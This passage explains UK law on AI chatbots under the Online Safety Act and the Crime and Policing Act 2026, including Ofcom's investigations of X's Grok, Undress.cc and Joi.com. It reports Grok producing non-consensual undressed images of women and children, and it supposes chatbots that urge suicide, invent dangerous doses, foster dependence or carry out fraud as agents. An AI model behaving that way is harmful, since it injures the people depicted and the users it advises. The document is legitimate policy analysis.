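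In its reply, Ofcom accepted that people found it slow and blamed the legal process, which requires it to consult on its policies, base decisions on good evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond before it rules against them. Smith (2026), who writes about internet law, argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a system that requires the regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Woods thought it too early to judge the Act because enforcement had only just begun.

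Ofcom's explanation accounts for its delay better than its caution. Consultation takes time whether a code is strict or lenient, so the need to consult does not explain why Ofcom included so little about design in its codes.

Other critics think the Act already goes too far, and one of their concerns is free expression. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that it is, and no judge reviews the post first. Suppose a member of the allotment forum writes something during a quarrel that might be a threat. The owner could be fined if she leaves it up and Ofcom later finds her systems inadequate, whereas deleting it would leave her with at most an annoyed member and a complaint to answer. She therefore has a reason to delete posts that a court would find lawful, and so does a large platform making millions of such decisions.

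Smith argues that the law must let platforms and users predict what it requires, and that giving Ofcom wide discretion to pursue companies would make that harder. Some of the supporters' demands can conflict with this need for predictability, because a broad duty to design services safely leaves a provider less certain of what it must do than a list of measures would.

Age checks also raise privacy concerns because adults may have to show their face or an identity document to a company they do not trust. The new guidance on encrypted groups creates a different problem because a platform could penalise a group without reading any of its messages. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The Act also lets Ofcom order a service to deal with terrorist or child abuse content, including child abuse content in private messages, where it thinks this necessary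 and proportionate. Critics worry that no service could follow such an order for encrypted messages without weakening encryption for everyone.

Small sites have the most practical complaint about the Act. According to Smith, the government estimated before the Act passed that it would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. Even if a forum owner with no lawyer runs a low-risk site and needs only a few measures, she must read enough guidance to be sure of that, and she knows that the maximum fine is £18 million. Ofcom would be very unlikely to fine her anything like that much, but she may still decide that the forum is not worth the worry.

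Exempting every small site would be too simple, because Ofcom has aimed much of its early enforcement at small services that posed serious risks. A better exemption would depend on risk as well as size. The owner would still have to show that her forum was low-risk, but in a much shorter assessment.

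## Which AI services the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act covers an AI service if its users can share material with each other, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it supplies pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom applies the first test to AI services as it does to an online forum, which the Act covers because members can see each other's posts.

The law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson observes in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act's categories mainly reflect older concerns, although Parliament passed it nearly a year after ChatGPT came out. Ofcom first explained how it applied those categories to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot had died, and after users of a chatbot platform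 had made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

### Three routes into the Act

**User-to-user services.** Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service is user-to-user if one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service that allows sharing qualifies even if nobody shares anything or sharing is a tiny part of the service. According to Ofcom, a chatbot meets this definition if users can share its answers with other users, or if several people can talk to it in a group chat. So does a service that lets people create chatbots and offer them to others.

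**Search services.** Under the Act, a search engine lets a person search more than one website or database. Ofcom gives the example of an AI tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. The furniture shop's chat window searches only the shop's delivery records, so it is not a search engine. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, suggests that the definition mainly separates search within one website from general search. On that reading, adding a second database, such as a product catalogue, might not make the chat window a search engine, although it could under a literal reading.

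It is also unclear whether the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers chatbots that get their results from another company's search engine. Under the Act, a service does not include a search engine that a different company controls. Taylor Wessing considers it an open question whether some AI companies have enough control. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* suggests that buying in results need not put a company outside the Act, since it counts DuckDuckGo, which relies mainly on other companies' indexes of the web, as a search service.

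**Providers of pornographic content.** The third route covers services that publish or display pornography themselves. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company that offers a content-generating tool on such a service has control over what the tool generates, so it is responsible even when a user typed the request. The company must use highly effective age checks, but this route imposes few other duties.

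This route does not cover text, so a companion chatbot that writes sexually explicit messages but produces no images, video or audio falls outside it, even if children use the chatbot. In January 2026, Ofcom used this route to begin investigating the age checks of Novi, a companion service, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

All three routes apply to foreign companies with links to the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. For user-to-user and search services, a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK also counts as a link. Ofcom lists several exemptions, including workplace tools open only to a closed group and services that schools provide for education. An employer's internal AI assistant can therefore be exempt even if staff share its answers with each other.

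### AI-made material that a user shares

The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines user-generated content to include anything a user generates, uploads or shares with an automated tool. If a member of an allotment forum uses AI to make a video of a famous gardener recommending a fraudulent investment and posts it there, the forum owner has the same duties over it as over a video filmed by an impersonator. Ofcom has confirmed that it does not matter whether the user made the content on the platform or elsewhere.

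This rule is practical as well as fair. If AI-made posts had different rules, the owner would have to work out how someone had made the video before she knew what to do about it.

The Act also covers some bots that post by themselves. A bot counts as a user if it interacts with users' content and the service provider does not control it. If a member connects another company's bot to the forum and it replies to posts, the owner must treat its replies as user content. If the owner installs her own bot, it is not a user, and Taylor Wessing concludes that what it writes is not user-generated content. But a member's post remains user content when the owner's bot displays it, so her duties would still cover an illegal post quoted in an automated summary.

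### Six invented services

The table assumes that each service has enough UK users and that no exemption applies.

| Invented service | Does the Act cover it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A social network with a built-in chatbot | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Members can see each other's posts |
| A chatbot that searches the web | Yes, as a search service | It searches more than one website |
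| A companion app with shareable characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service | People can talk to characters that other users have created |
| A standalone chatbot that writes only text | No | Its user cannot share answers on the service, and it does not search |
| An image generator without sharing | Only if it can make pornographic images, and then mainly for age checks | The kind of image it can produce |
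| A model downloaded to a laptop | Probably not | It runs without the internet |

Standalone chatbots are the main gap in the Act's coverage. In December 2025 Ofcom explained that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot must meet all three conditions to stay outside the Act, so one new feature can bring it under the Act. For example, adding a public gallery of conversations would make it a user-to-user service.

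Taylor Wessing shows how fine this distinction is by comparing two companion services. Replika gives each user a private AI companion, so users don't encounter each other's content. Girlfriend GPT seems to be a user-to-user service because users can share the characters they create, though a lonely teenager could have the same conversation on either service.

Another reason the image generator is difficult to classify is that its developer may block explicit requests, but some users may still get past the filter. The more easily they can, the harder it is for the company to argue that the service cannot generate pornography.

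The *Online Safety Act 2023* appears to do little to regulate an AI model once it has been downloaded to a laptop. This is an inference from the Act's definition of an internet service as one "made available by means of the internet". The criminal law still applies to what the laptop's owner makes with the model. The website that offers the download is an internet service. It may also be a user-to-user service if its users upload models, because the Act's definition of content includes data of any description. Rei-Anderson doubts whether a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, could effectively assess the risks of each one.

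### Answers that only one person sees

The Online Safety Act can cover a service without covering everything its chatbot writes. A 15-year-old might ask a social network's built-in chatbot for a diet and get a plan for starving herself. If another member had posted the plan, the network would have had to keep it from her. But the network controls the chatbot, and nobody else can see the reply, so the plan is probably not user-generated content.

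A user-to-user service's main safety duties concern user-generated content. Taylor Wessing suggests that the network might have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment without having a duty to act on what the chatbot writes.

The rules for search services may reach further. Taylor Wessing points out that "search results" means content a search engine presents in response to a user's request, and that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's material. An answer that a model composes from several web pages could therefore count as a search result. Rei-Anderson reads the Act more narrowly and would include at most the material that the chatbot finds. He is unsure about even that, because the chatbot, rather than the user, may be making the search.

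If a chatbot found accurate pages about a medicine and then added a dangerous dose it had made up, the whole answer could be a search result under the wider reading. Under the narrower one, the duties would cover the accurate pages but not the dose. If the chatbot answered a question without searching, that answer might not be a search result under either reading.

Some of the duties also make little sense for a chatbot's private answers. A provider assessing its risks must consider how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, but an answer can hurt someone without spreading. A forum can remove an illegal post before most members see it, whereas a chatbot's only reader has usually finished the answer before anyone could take it down. The provider therefore has to use training or a filter to prevent the answer, and the model may answer the same question differently next time.

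Harm can also build up over many messages. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). A child might come to rely on a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends, even if none of its replies contains anything prohibited. The Act recognises cumulative harm, including harm from repeatedly seeing the same kind of content, but only when the harm comes from content that the duties cover. Hundreds of kind, private replies would be hard to fit into any category of harmful content.

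### Whose intent makes an answer illegal

Many crimes depend on intent. For example, someone who encourages another person's suicide commits an offence only if they intend to encourage it. A platform judging such a message therefore has to consider the user's intent and any likely defence as well as the words.

A chatbot has no intent that a criminal court would recognise. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that the Act does not expressly settle whether the intent can come from the chatbot's provider or its user. The firm adds that intent may be easier to infer when a bot follows fixed rules than when an AI model generates unpredictable replies.

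The analysis omits a subsection in Part 11 of the Act that partly answers the question. When a platform judges content from a bot, it must consider the state of mind of the person it can assume controls the bot, or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

Judging a bot's message by the intent of whoever controls the bot works well for fraudulent investment offers, since that person plainly wants the money, but badly for a chatbot that, unprompted, urges a depressed man to kill himself. The company that controls the chatbot almost certainly did not intend this, so the message may not be illegal content, although the same words from a person who meant them would be.

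The problem matters less for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to make or possess largely regardless of motive. It does not affect the duties to protect children from legal but harmful content, because those duties concern the content's effect on a child, not the intent behind it. The suicide example is therefore most troubling when the user is an adult, because only the illegal content duties protect adults.

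### How many children and adults use chatbots

Ofcom published new figures on 24 November 2026 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). In August and September it had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Children of the Digital Age reports these results for the children:

- 81% of those who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months.
- 53% of the chatbot users had used one for schoolwork or homework.
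- 9% of the chatbot users had used one for company or for someone to talk to.

Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that the comparable figure for adults was 64%, and that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. It gives the 81% figure for 11- to 17-year-olds, so that figure may not include the youngest children surveyed.

If the 81% figure holds for the whole age range, about 7% of online children had used a chatbot for company, or two in a class of 30. The number who confide in chatbots could be higher, because a child who asks one for advice about a friend may not think of this as using it for company. The survey relies on what children remember doing and cannot show whether it harmed them.

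Many of these children probably use services the Act already covers, because ChatGPT and other mainstream chatbots can search the web. But a chatbot rarely needs to search the web to reply to a lonely child. The conversations that most worry parents are therefore among those the Act is least likely to reach, even on a covered service.

### Whether the Act already reached further than Ofcom accepted

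Ofcom was slow to explain the Act's limits clearly. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, chief executive of the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused" and pressed it to regulate them more tightly under the existing Act (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, 2025). MLex reported that Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach as "case by case", and that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area.

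That November, Ofcom published *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a paper on AI search tools that expressly took no view on whether any particular company's tool was a regulated search service. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records that the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained the same month that ministers and Ofcom had given MPs conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI. Ofcom set out its three conditions a month later. It explained the Act's limits again in February 2026, when it announced the next steps in its investigation of X (Ofcom, 2026).

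The argument that the Act already covered more depends on its broad wording. A person who prompts a chatbot is arguably using an automated tool to generate content, so the answer could count as the user's content even though the model wrote it. If the app lets users share answers, another user "may" encounter this one, even if nobody shares it. With this reading and the wider reading of "search results", Ofcom could have applied the safety duties to much of what the leading chatbots write.

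By contrast, Rei-Anderson argues that Parliament built the Act around limiting the spread of illegal and harmful content, so an answer that stays in a private chat would probably not qualify as user-generated content. He therefore questions Ofcom's claim, in its 2024 letter, that anything a user-made chatbot writes is user-generated content.

Which side is right depends on who generates the reply. Suppose one user creates a character that imitates a dead girl, and a second user talks to it. If the reply counts as the creator's content, made with a tool the creator set up, another user has encountered it and Ofcom is right. If the second user generated it by typing a prompt, nobody else has seen it. Ofcom's reading is more convincing when the harmful reply came from the creator's instructions than when it came from the company's underlying model. The character's name, picture and description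 are user content in either case.

Two details of the Act favour the narrow reading. A service can count as user-to-user even if nobody actually shares anything on it, but Parliament did not repeat that rule in the definition of user-generated content. The Act's pornography provisions also make companies responsible for what their AI tools generate, but Parliament wrote no similar rule for user-to-user services.

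The broad reading is therefore more persuasive about which services the Act covers than about which of their answers it covers. Ofcom could reasonably have said earlier that a chatbot with live web search was a search service. Showing that the Act made companies responsible for every private answer would have been much harder. Taylor Wessing expected test cases to settle some of these questions, but the government has since taken powers to change the Act itself.

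## Ofcom's investigations of AI services

By December 2026 Ofcom had used the Online Safety Act against a social network with a built-in image generator, a website that makes fake nudes and an AI companion service. Only the case against the fake-nudes website is known to have ended in a fine. The investigation of the social network, X, drew far more attention, but Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

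### X and the Grok images

In late 2025, people discovered that Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, would edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a deluge of photorealistic fakes of women and children. Grok has its own account on X, so people could make a fake and share it with other users on the same platform.

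Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the investigation initially covered X's duties to protect all UK users from illegal content, specifically intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, and to protect children from pornography. Ofcom also examined whether X had properly assessed these risks and how it handled users' reports and complaints.

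For an AI product, the most important of these duties may be updating the risk assessment before making a significant change. Letting a chatbot edit photographs changes what a platform's users can do to each other. If X did that without reassessing the risks, it could have broken the law even if its moderators deleted every illegal picture within minutes, because Ofcom judges whether X had adequate systems rather than ruling on individual pictures.

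The case may also have to settle whether Grok's pictures were user-generated content. The Act's main duties cover such content, and a platform's own bot does not count as a user. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, so X might argue that it controls the Grok account and that the pictures are not user-generated. Ofcom could reply that someone who asks Grok for a picture is generating it with an automated tool, and that the Act treats content made this way as the user's own. X's argument would not apply to pictures that users saved and posted again themselves.

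X changed Grok within days, and by 15 January it said it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported a narrower promise, that Grok would stop undressing images of real people in places where this is illegal. If the block depends on location, someone abroad could still make a fake intimate image of a British woman and post it on X. X would then have to deal with it like any other illegal image that people in the UK might see.

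Ofcom's investigation was probably one reason for the change, but X was under pressure elsewhere too. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, mentions a similar inquiry in California and others around the world.

Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open and sent X legally binding demands for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would also test X and Grok over the next few weeks, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Such tests let Ofcom check a company's claims directly, but these began after X had changed Grok, so Ofcom still needs X's records and other people's evidence for the weeks when the problem was worst.

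The latest update came on 14 October, nine months into the case. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, but only in specific conditions. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children without ruling on whether X had broken them, but it may return to them if new information appears.

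The investigation now covers X's duties on illegal content, including how it handles reports and complaints about it. It still covers sexual images of children, because those images are illegal whatever the viewer's age. Narrowing the case should speed it up, but Ofcom may never decide whether X properly assessed the risks to children. For now, X also faces no penalty over an age check that did not always work.

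By early December, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision, which must come before any fine. It was still gathering evidence on whether there were reasonable grounds to believe X had failed in its duties, and had promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom has meanwhile been dealing with X over hate and terrorist content. In May X promised to review UK users' reports of such material, and in October Ofcom announced that it had received X's first quarterly report. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that Ofcom confirmed these promises were separate from the Grok investigation.

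### The standalone Grok app and the data protection investigation

People can also use Grok outside X, in a standalone app. A man could use the app to make a fake nude of a colleague and keep the picture on his phone. Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images like this one, because no other user encounters them and Grok does not search the internet to make them. If the man posted the picture on X, X would have duties to deal with it, but on Ofcom's reading those duties would not require xAI to make its app refuse the request.

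Ofcom was still considering whether to open a narrower investigation into xAI's app, under the rule that services publishing pornography must use age checks to keep children out. That investigation would concern who could see the pictures, so the colleague's consent would be irrelevant. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the X case, whose last entry is for October, lists no investigation of xAI.

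Criminal law covers some of what the Act leaves out. When the Grok reports appeared, it was already an offence to possess a sexual image of a child, real or artificial, or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. On 6 February, three days after Ofcom's statement, it also became an offence to create or request such an image of an adult. The police could now pursue the man with the app, but only if someone found out about the picture. The new offence gave Ofcom no new power over xAI.

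The ICO, the data protection regulator, could investigate both companies. Data protection law applies whether or not a service lets its users share content. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company that processes it has obligations to that person even if nobody else sees the result.

The ICO opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February, covering both the development and deployment of Grok. Ofcom said the ICO would look at whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The ICO can therefore ask xAI about decisions it made before anyone used Grok, but Ofcom cannot do so when investigating illegal images from the standalone app.

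Data protection law also has a gap, because a sexual image of someone who does not exist may not be anyone's personal data. The ICO's maximum percentage fine is lower than Ofcom's.

### The nudification site Undress.cc

Ofcom had already taken action against a "nudification" site, Undress.cc. Itai Tech Ltd ran the site, whose AI tools let users edit a picture so that the person in it seemed to be naked, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*.

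Ofcom treated Itai Tech as a provider of pornography, so the company had to use highly effective age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the case opened on 9 May 2025. Itai Tech blocked visitors with UK internet addresses shortly afterwards, but did not answer an information notice that Ofcom sent on 24 June. Ofcom expanded its investigation to cover the failure to reply and issued a provisional decision on 17 September. The company provided the information only after that decision.

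On 20 November, Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for failing to comply with the notice. It took the UK block into account when setting the larger fine. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September 2026 had to pay £700,000 for having no age checks. The difference is weak evidence of how seriously Ofcom takes AI, because fines also depend on factors such as the company's revenue.

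Itai Tech paid £55,000, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026. Few other companies have done the same. Itai Tech's payment was about 41% of the total that Griffiths said providers had paid by October.

The company withdrew from the UK instead of introducing age checks. Ofcom has generally treated such withdrawals as progress. Four file-sharing services that Ofcom investigated over child sexual abuse material also blocked UK visitors, and it considered that such blocks had made people in the UK significantly less likely to see illegal or harmful content.

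A block does less to protect the people in the photographs. It doesn't stop someone in Lyon from uploading a picture of a woman in Leeds, or her neighbour from doing so through a VPN. Itai Tech broke its duty to check users' ages, but its withdrawal protected her more than those checks would have, since any adult who passed them could still have uploaded her picture.

### The AI companion service Joi.com

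On the day it closed the Itai Tech case, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, whose site Joi.com offers AI characters as companions. Ofcom said the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. UK users were less than 5% of the total, so Novi could probably leave the UK without losing most of its business.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) also concerns children's access to pornography, but it cites section 12 of the Act, which sets the duties of user-to-user services towards children, rather than the rule for companies that publish their own pornography. Ofcom suspects that Novi did not have highly effective age checks and did not carry out and record the children's access assessment that section 36 requires.

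The choice of section 12 matters because user-to-user services have much wider duties than publishers of pornography, including duties on illegal content. If Ofcom is right that Joi.com is a user-to-user service, Novi must do more than check users' ages. But the investigation does not cover whether an AI companion might encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it. The case was still open in June 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

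### Routes, times and results

| Service | Legal route | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undress.cc, run by Itai Tech | Provider of pornography: age checks | Just over six months from opening to fine | £55,000 in fines, which the company paid; UK visitors blocked |
| X, including the Grok account | User-to-user service: illegal content and, until October 2026, protection of children | Nearly 11 months by early December 2026 | No decision; X changed Grok and fixed an age check |
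| Joi.com, run by Novi | User-to-user service: age checks and assessment of children's access | At least five months | No known decision |
| Standalone Grok app, run by xAI | None for the illegal images; possibly age checks for pornography | No known investigation by Ofcom | None under the Act |

Ofcom finished the case in which the duty was easiest to check. An official could find out whether Undress.cc had age checks by visiting the site. It is harder to judge whether X took proportionate steps against illegal images, because Ofcom has to establish which risks the company identified, what it did about them and what else it could reasonably have done. Much of that evidence is inside X. New AI features will often raise similar questions, so those cases will probably take longer than six months.

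The delay matters more for AI than for most products because companies change their models and features so often. Ofcom may rule on a version of Grok that no longer exists. Such a ruling could still show other companies what a proper risk assessment involves, but it would come too late for the people whose pictures had already circulated.

Both X and Itai Tech acted long before Ofcom reached a decision. X announced changes to Grok within three days of the investigation opening, and Itai Tech blocked UK users soon after its case began. An investigation can therefore do some good before Ofcom decides whether to impose a fine. But Ofcom intervened in both cases only after the services were in use, and the Act does not require companies to get its approval before releasing an AI feature.

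These cases are a poor basis for judging how well AI companies in general comply. The services involved were among 94 sites and apps that Ofcom had investigated by mid-January 2026, and these cases all involve sexual images or pornography. None is about a chatbot that encouraged suicide or gave a child dangerous advice. Such replies may be rare on the services the Act covers, but they may also fall outside its duties or go unreported because only one person sees them. According to Ofcom, four in five online children now use chatbots, so it would be rash to infer from the lack of cases that chatbots are safe.

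The number of cases may also understate the Act's effect. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments from services of all kinds and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or more information. Snapchat's first revision was inadequate, so Ofcom warned that it was considering formal action. The company then reassessed all its risks and was not fined. AI companies may have made similar changes in response to Ofcom's questions without anyone outside knowing.

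These cases also have not shown whether Ofcom's interpretation of the Act would survive in court. Itai Tech paid its fine, and Ofcom has not issued a decision that X could appeal. If Ofcom rules against X, the company will have the money and a strong reason to appeal. Judges may then have to decide whether a picture that Grok made at a user's request legally counts as the user's content or X's.

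## The 2026 powers to bring all chatbots under the Act

On 15 February 2026, less than two weeks after Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the standalone Grok app over illegal images, the UK government (2026) announced that it would change the law. Ministers asked Parliament for a power to write new duties for chatbots later, rather than drafting them immediately. Parliament granted the power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. Ministers had still not used it when they opened a consultation on it on 8 December.

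### What section 216A lets ministers change

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. This section lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations for two purposes. The first is to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, such as a fake intimate image of a colleague. The second is to reduce the risk of harm from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

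The second purpose matters because a chatbot can help with a crime without writing anything illegal. For example, a list of the security questions that banks ask callers is lawful, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate a bank.

An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of the service. The definition covers standalone chatbots, image generators, a social network's built-in chatbot and a furniture shop's AI chat window. It probably excludes a model that runs offline on a laptop.

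Ministers can give companies that provide AI services much the same illegal content duties as social networks and search engines. A company would have to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to reduce it, handle complaints and keep records. Ministers can also require companies to report AI-made child sexual abuse material, deal with fraudulent advertisements and pay fees to Ofcom. Ofcom could receive its usual powers to demand information, impose fines and write codes of practice.

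Regulations can make AI companies guard against all illegal content, even where the equivalent duty on a forum or social network covers only priority offences. There is some logic to this stricter duty, since AI companies can train their models to refuse, a kind of control that forum owners do not have over what members write.

Ministers can also rewrite any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool, and they will probably need to. The government wants to tackle chatbot messages that encourage suicide. Unless the regulations specify whose intent counts, however, a company could argue that such messages are not illegal content because nobody intended the encouragement.

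Ministers cannot use the power to change the Act's definition of harm. They can use it to regulate a foreign company only if the company's service has links with the UK. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes such a service as one that people in the UK can use and that poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the regulations in draft.

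### The consultation of December 2026

The consultation, *AI chatbots: closing gaps and updating the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties*, closes on 26 January 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how, not whether, to close the gaps and is proposing a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

A new category would avoid some of the legal problems of treating a chatbot as a forum or a search engine, such as deciding whether an answer composed from several web pages is a "search result". The duties could also suit private conversations, where a company has to prevent an illegal answer because it cannot remove it in time.

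Section 216A is wide enough to close a second gap too. The government's announcement focuses on chatbots wholly outside the Act, but the answers a chatbot gives privately on a covered service may also escape the main safety duties. If the regulations covered only standalone chatbots, a social network's built-in chatbot could end up with weaker duties than a small rival's standalone one.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is consulting on image, video and audio generators, and on agents, which are tools that act on a user's behalf. News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators. An image generator that doesn't let users share pictures is currently covered only if it can make pornography, and then the main requirement is age checks. Under the proposals, its provider would have to assess and reduce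 the risk of people using it to make illegal images.

Agents are harder to regulate through rules about content. Suppose a man tells an agent to sell tickets to a concert that does not exist. The agent writes an advertisement, posts it on a marketplace, answers buyers' questions and sends them payment details. Each message might look ordinary, but together they make up a fraud. The power's second purpose, which covers the use of AI to commit offences, fits this case better than the first. The marketplace already has duties over the advertisement, but the agent's provider might detect the fraud earlier because it has the man's instructions.

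Without exemptions, a furniture shop might have to assess the risk that its chat window would produce terrorist material. Ministers can exempt particular kinds of service or set a threshold that a service must reach before the duties apply, and The News International reports that the consultation covers targeted exemptions. A threshold based only on the number of users would be a poor choice, because some of the worst image tools have few users. A threshold based on the service's purpose would suit the shop better, but it would give companies a reason to describe their products as narrowly as possible.

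Providers would have to carry out an illegal content risk assessment and act on its results. The Act's existing maximum fines would apply to those that did not.

The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027 but has not announced when companies would have to comply. The Online Safety Act's illegal content duties took effect about 17 months after it became law, partly because Ofcom had to write codes first. A similar wait after regulations in mid-2027 would delay the chatbot duties until late 2028, although Ofcom now has codes it could adapt.

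Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations appear first. The regulations are not due until 2027, so the government will have to make that report.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned in February that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act he already considered too prescriptive. The government agrees that chatbots need their own duties, arguing in its memorandum that they work differently from social media and search engines. Fava's concern about complexity is still fair, because a company with a chatbot that searches the web, makes images and lets users share them might have to work out which of three sets of rules applied to each answer. One set of duties for everything an AI service generates would be simpler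 than extra rules for the services that the present categories miss.

On the same day, the government launched a separate taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. It can recommend ways to help people recognise such content, but it cannot impose rules.

### New offences and the 48-hour removal duty

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also created offences that do not depend on future regulations under section 216A. One concerns AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The images were already illegal, but the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the models were not. These models can produce highly realistic images, often with the likeness of a real child. The Act also extends the law against "paedophile manuals" to cover AI-generated abuse material.

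This offence applies to the model as well as the images it makes, so it can cover a model kept on a laptop, which the Online Safety Act probably does not. Police who found such a model on a suspect's computer would not have to prove that he had used it. The offence does not cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it. Developers who want to check whether their models can produce such images face a different legal problem, which the next section covers.

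A second offence deals with nudification tools, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Lords had also wanted to criminalise possession of such tools. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told MPs that this would make little difference, partly because people use many of these tools online without possessing them. That is true of sites such as Undress.cc, but less so of software that people download and run on their own computers.

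The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the offences on both kinds of image generator apply to companies as well as individuals. The Act also makes companies easier to prosecute. Since 29 June 2026, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, the company commits it as well. The rule does not apply where all the conduct took place abroad, unless the company would have been guilty had it done the same thing itself. The rule may therefore be of limited use against a nudification business with no staff in the UK.

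MLex reports that platforms also have a new duty when they are notified of an intimate image shared without consent. They must remove it within 48 hours and stop people uploading it again. Preventing new uploads may help victims more than the deadline, because otherwise they could spend months reporting new copies. In the Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, supporters of the government's approach argued that the deadline would work better alongside hash matching than alone.

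The duty to remove an image from a platform is less useful against the tool that made it, because an image generator can still produce a slightly different version that hash matching fails to recognise.

Section 255 brings the Act into force in stages rather than all at Royal Assent. Some provisions, including the power over chatbots, began on 29 April, and others began two months later. The rest start on dates that ministers choose. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave 29 June as the date on which the Act would take effect, but that date applies only to the second group.

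### Whether supplying a harmful chatbot is now a crime

Law firms have published conflicting accounts of what the Act does about chatbots in general. Wiggin wrote that the Act makes it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* made the same claim. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (June 2026) described the offence as a proposal that the Lords had approved on 18 March.

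The Lords added the offence to the bill in March, through amendments from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, but it was later dropped. The government instead offered MPs a promise to report on progress. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Conservatives cast 46 of the votes in her favour.

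The enacted text matches that record. Part 17 of the Act contains the power to regulate chatbots and the requirement for a progress report, which the government had offered in place of the offence. It does not make supplying a harmful chatbot a crime. Wiggin and Clyde & Co appear to have described the bill as it stood in March. RPC was right that the offence was not law, but by June Parliament was no longer considering it.

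A company can still commit one of the narrower offences, for instance by supplying a nudification tool. But this Act does not make it an offence to supply a general-purpose chatbot that explains how to plan an attack.

### Kidron's case for risk assessment before release

Kidron wanted companies to face criminal liability for dangerous chatbots, and to have to look for the dangers first. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* gives the text of one amendment, which covered content that promotes terrorism, threatens national security or encourages activity that endangers the public. It would have created three offences:

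- supplying a chatbot that produces such content;
- supplying one without assessing the risk that it might;
- finding such a risk and releasing the chatbot without taking steps to reduce it.

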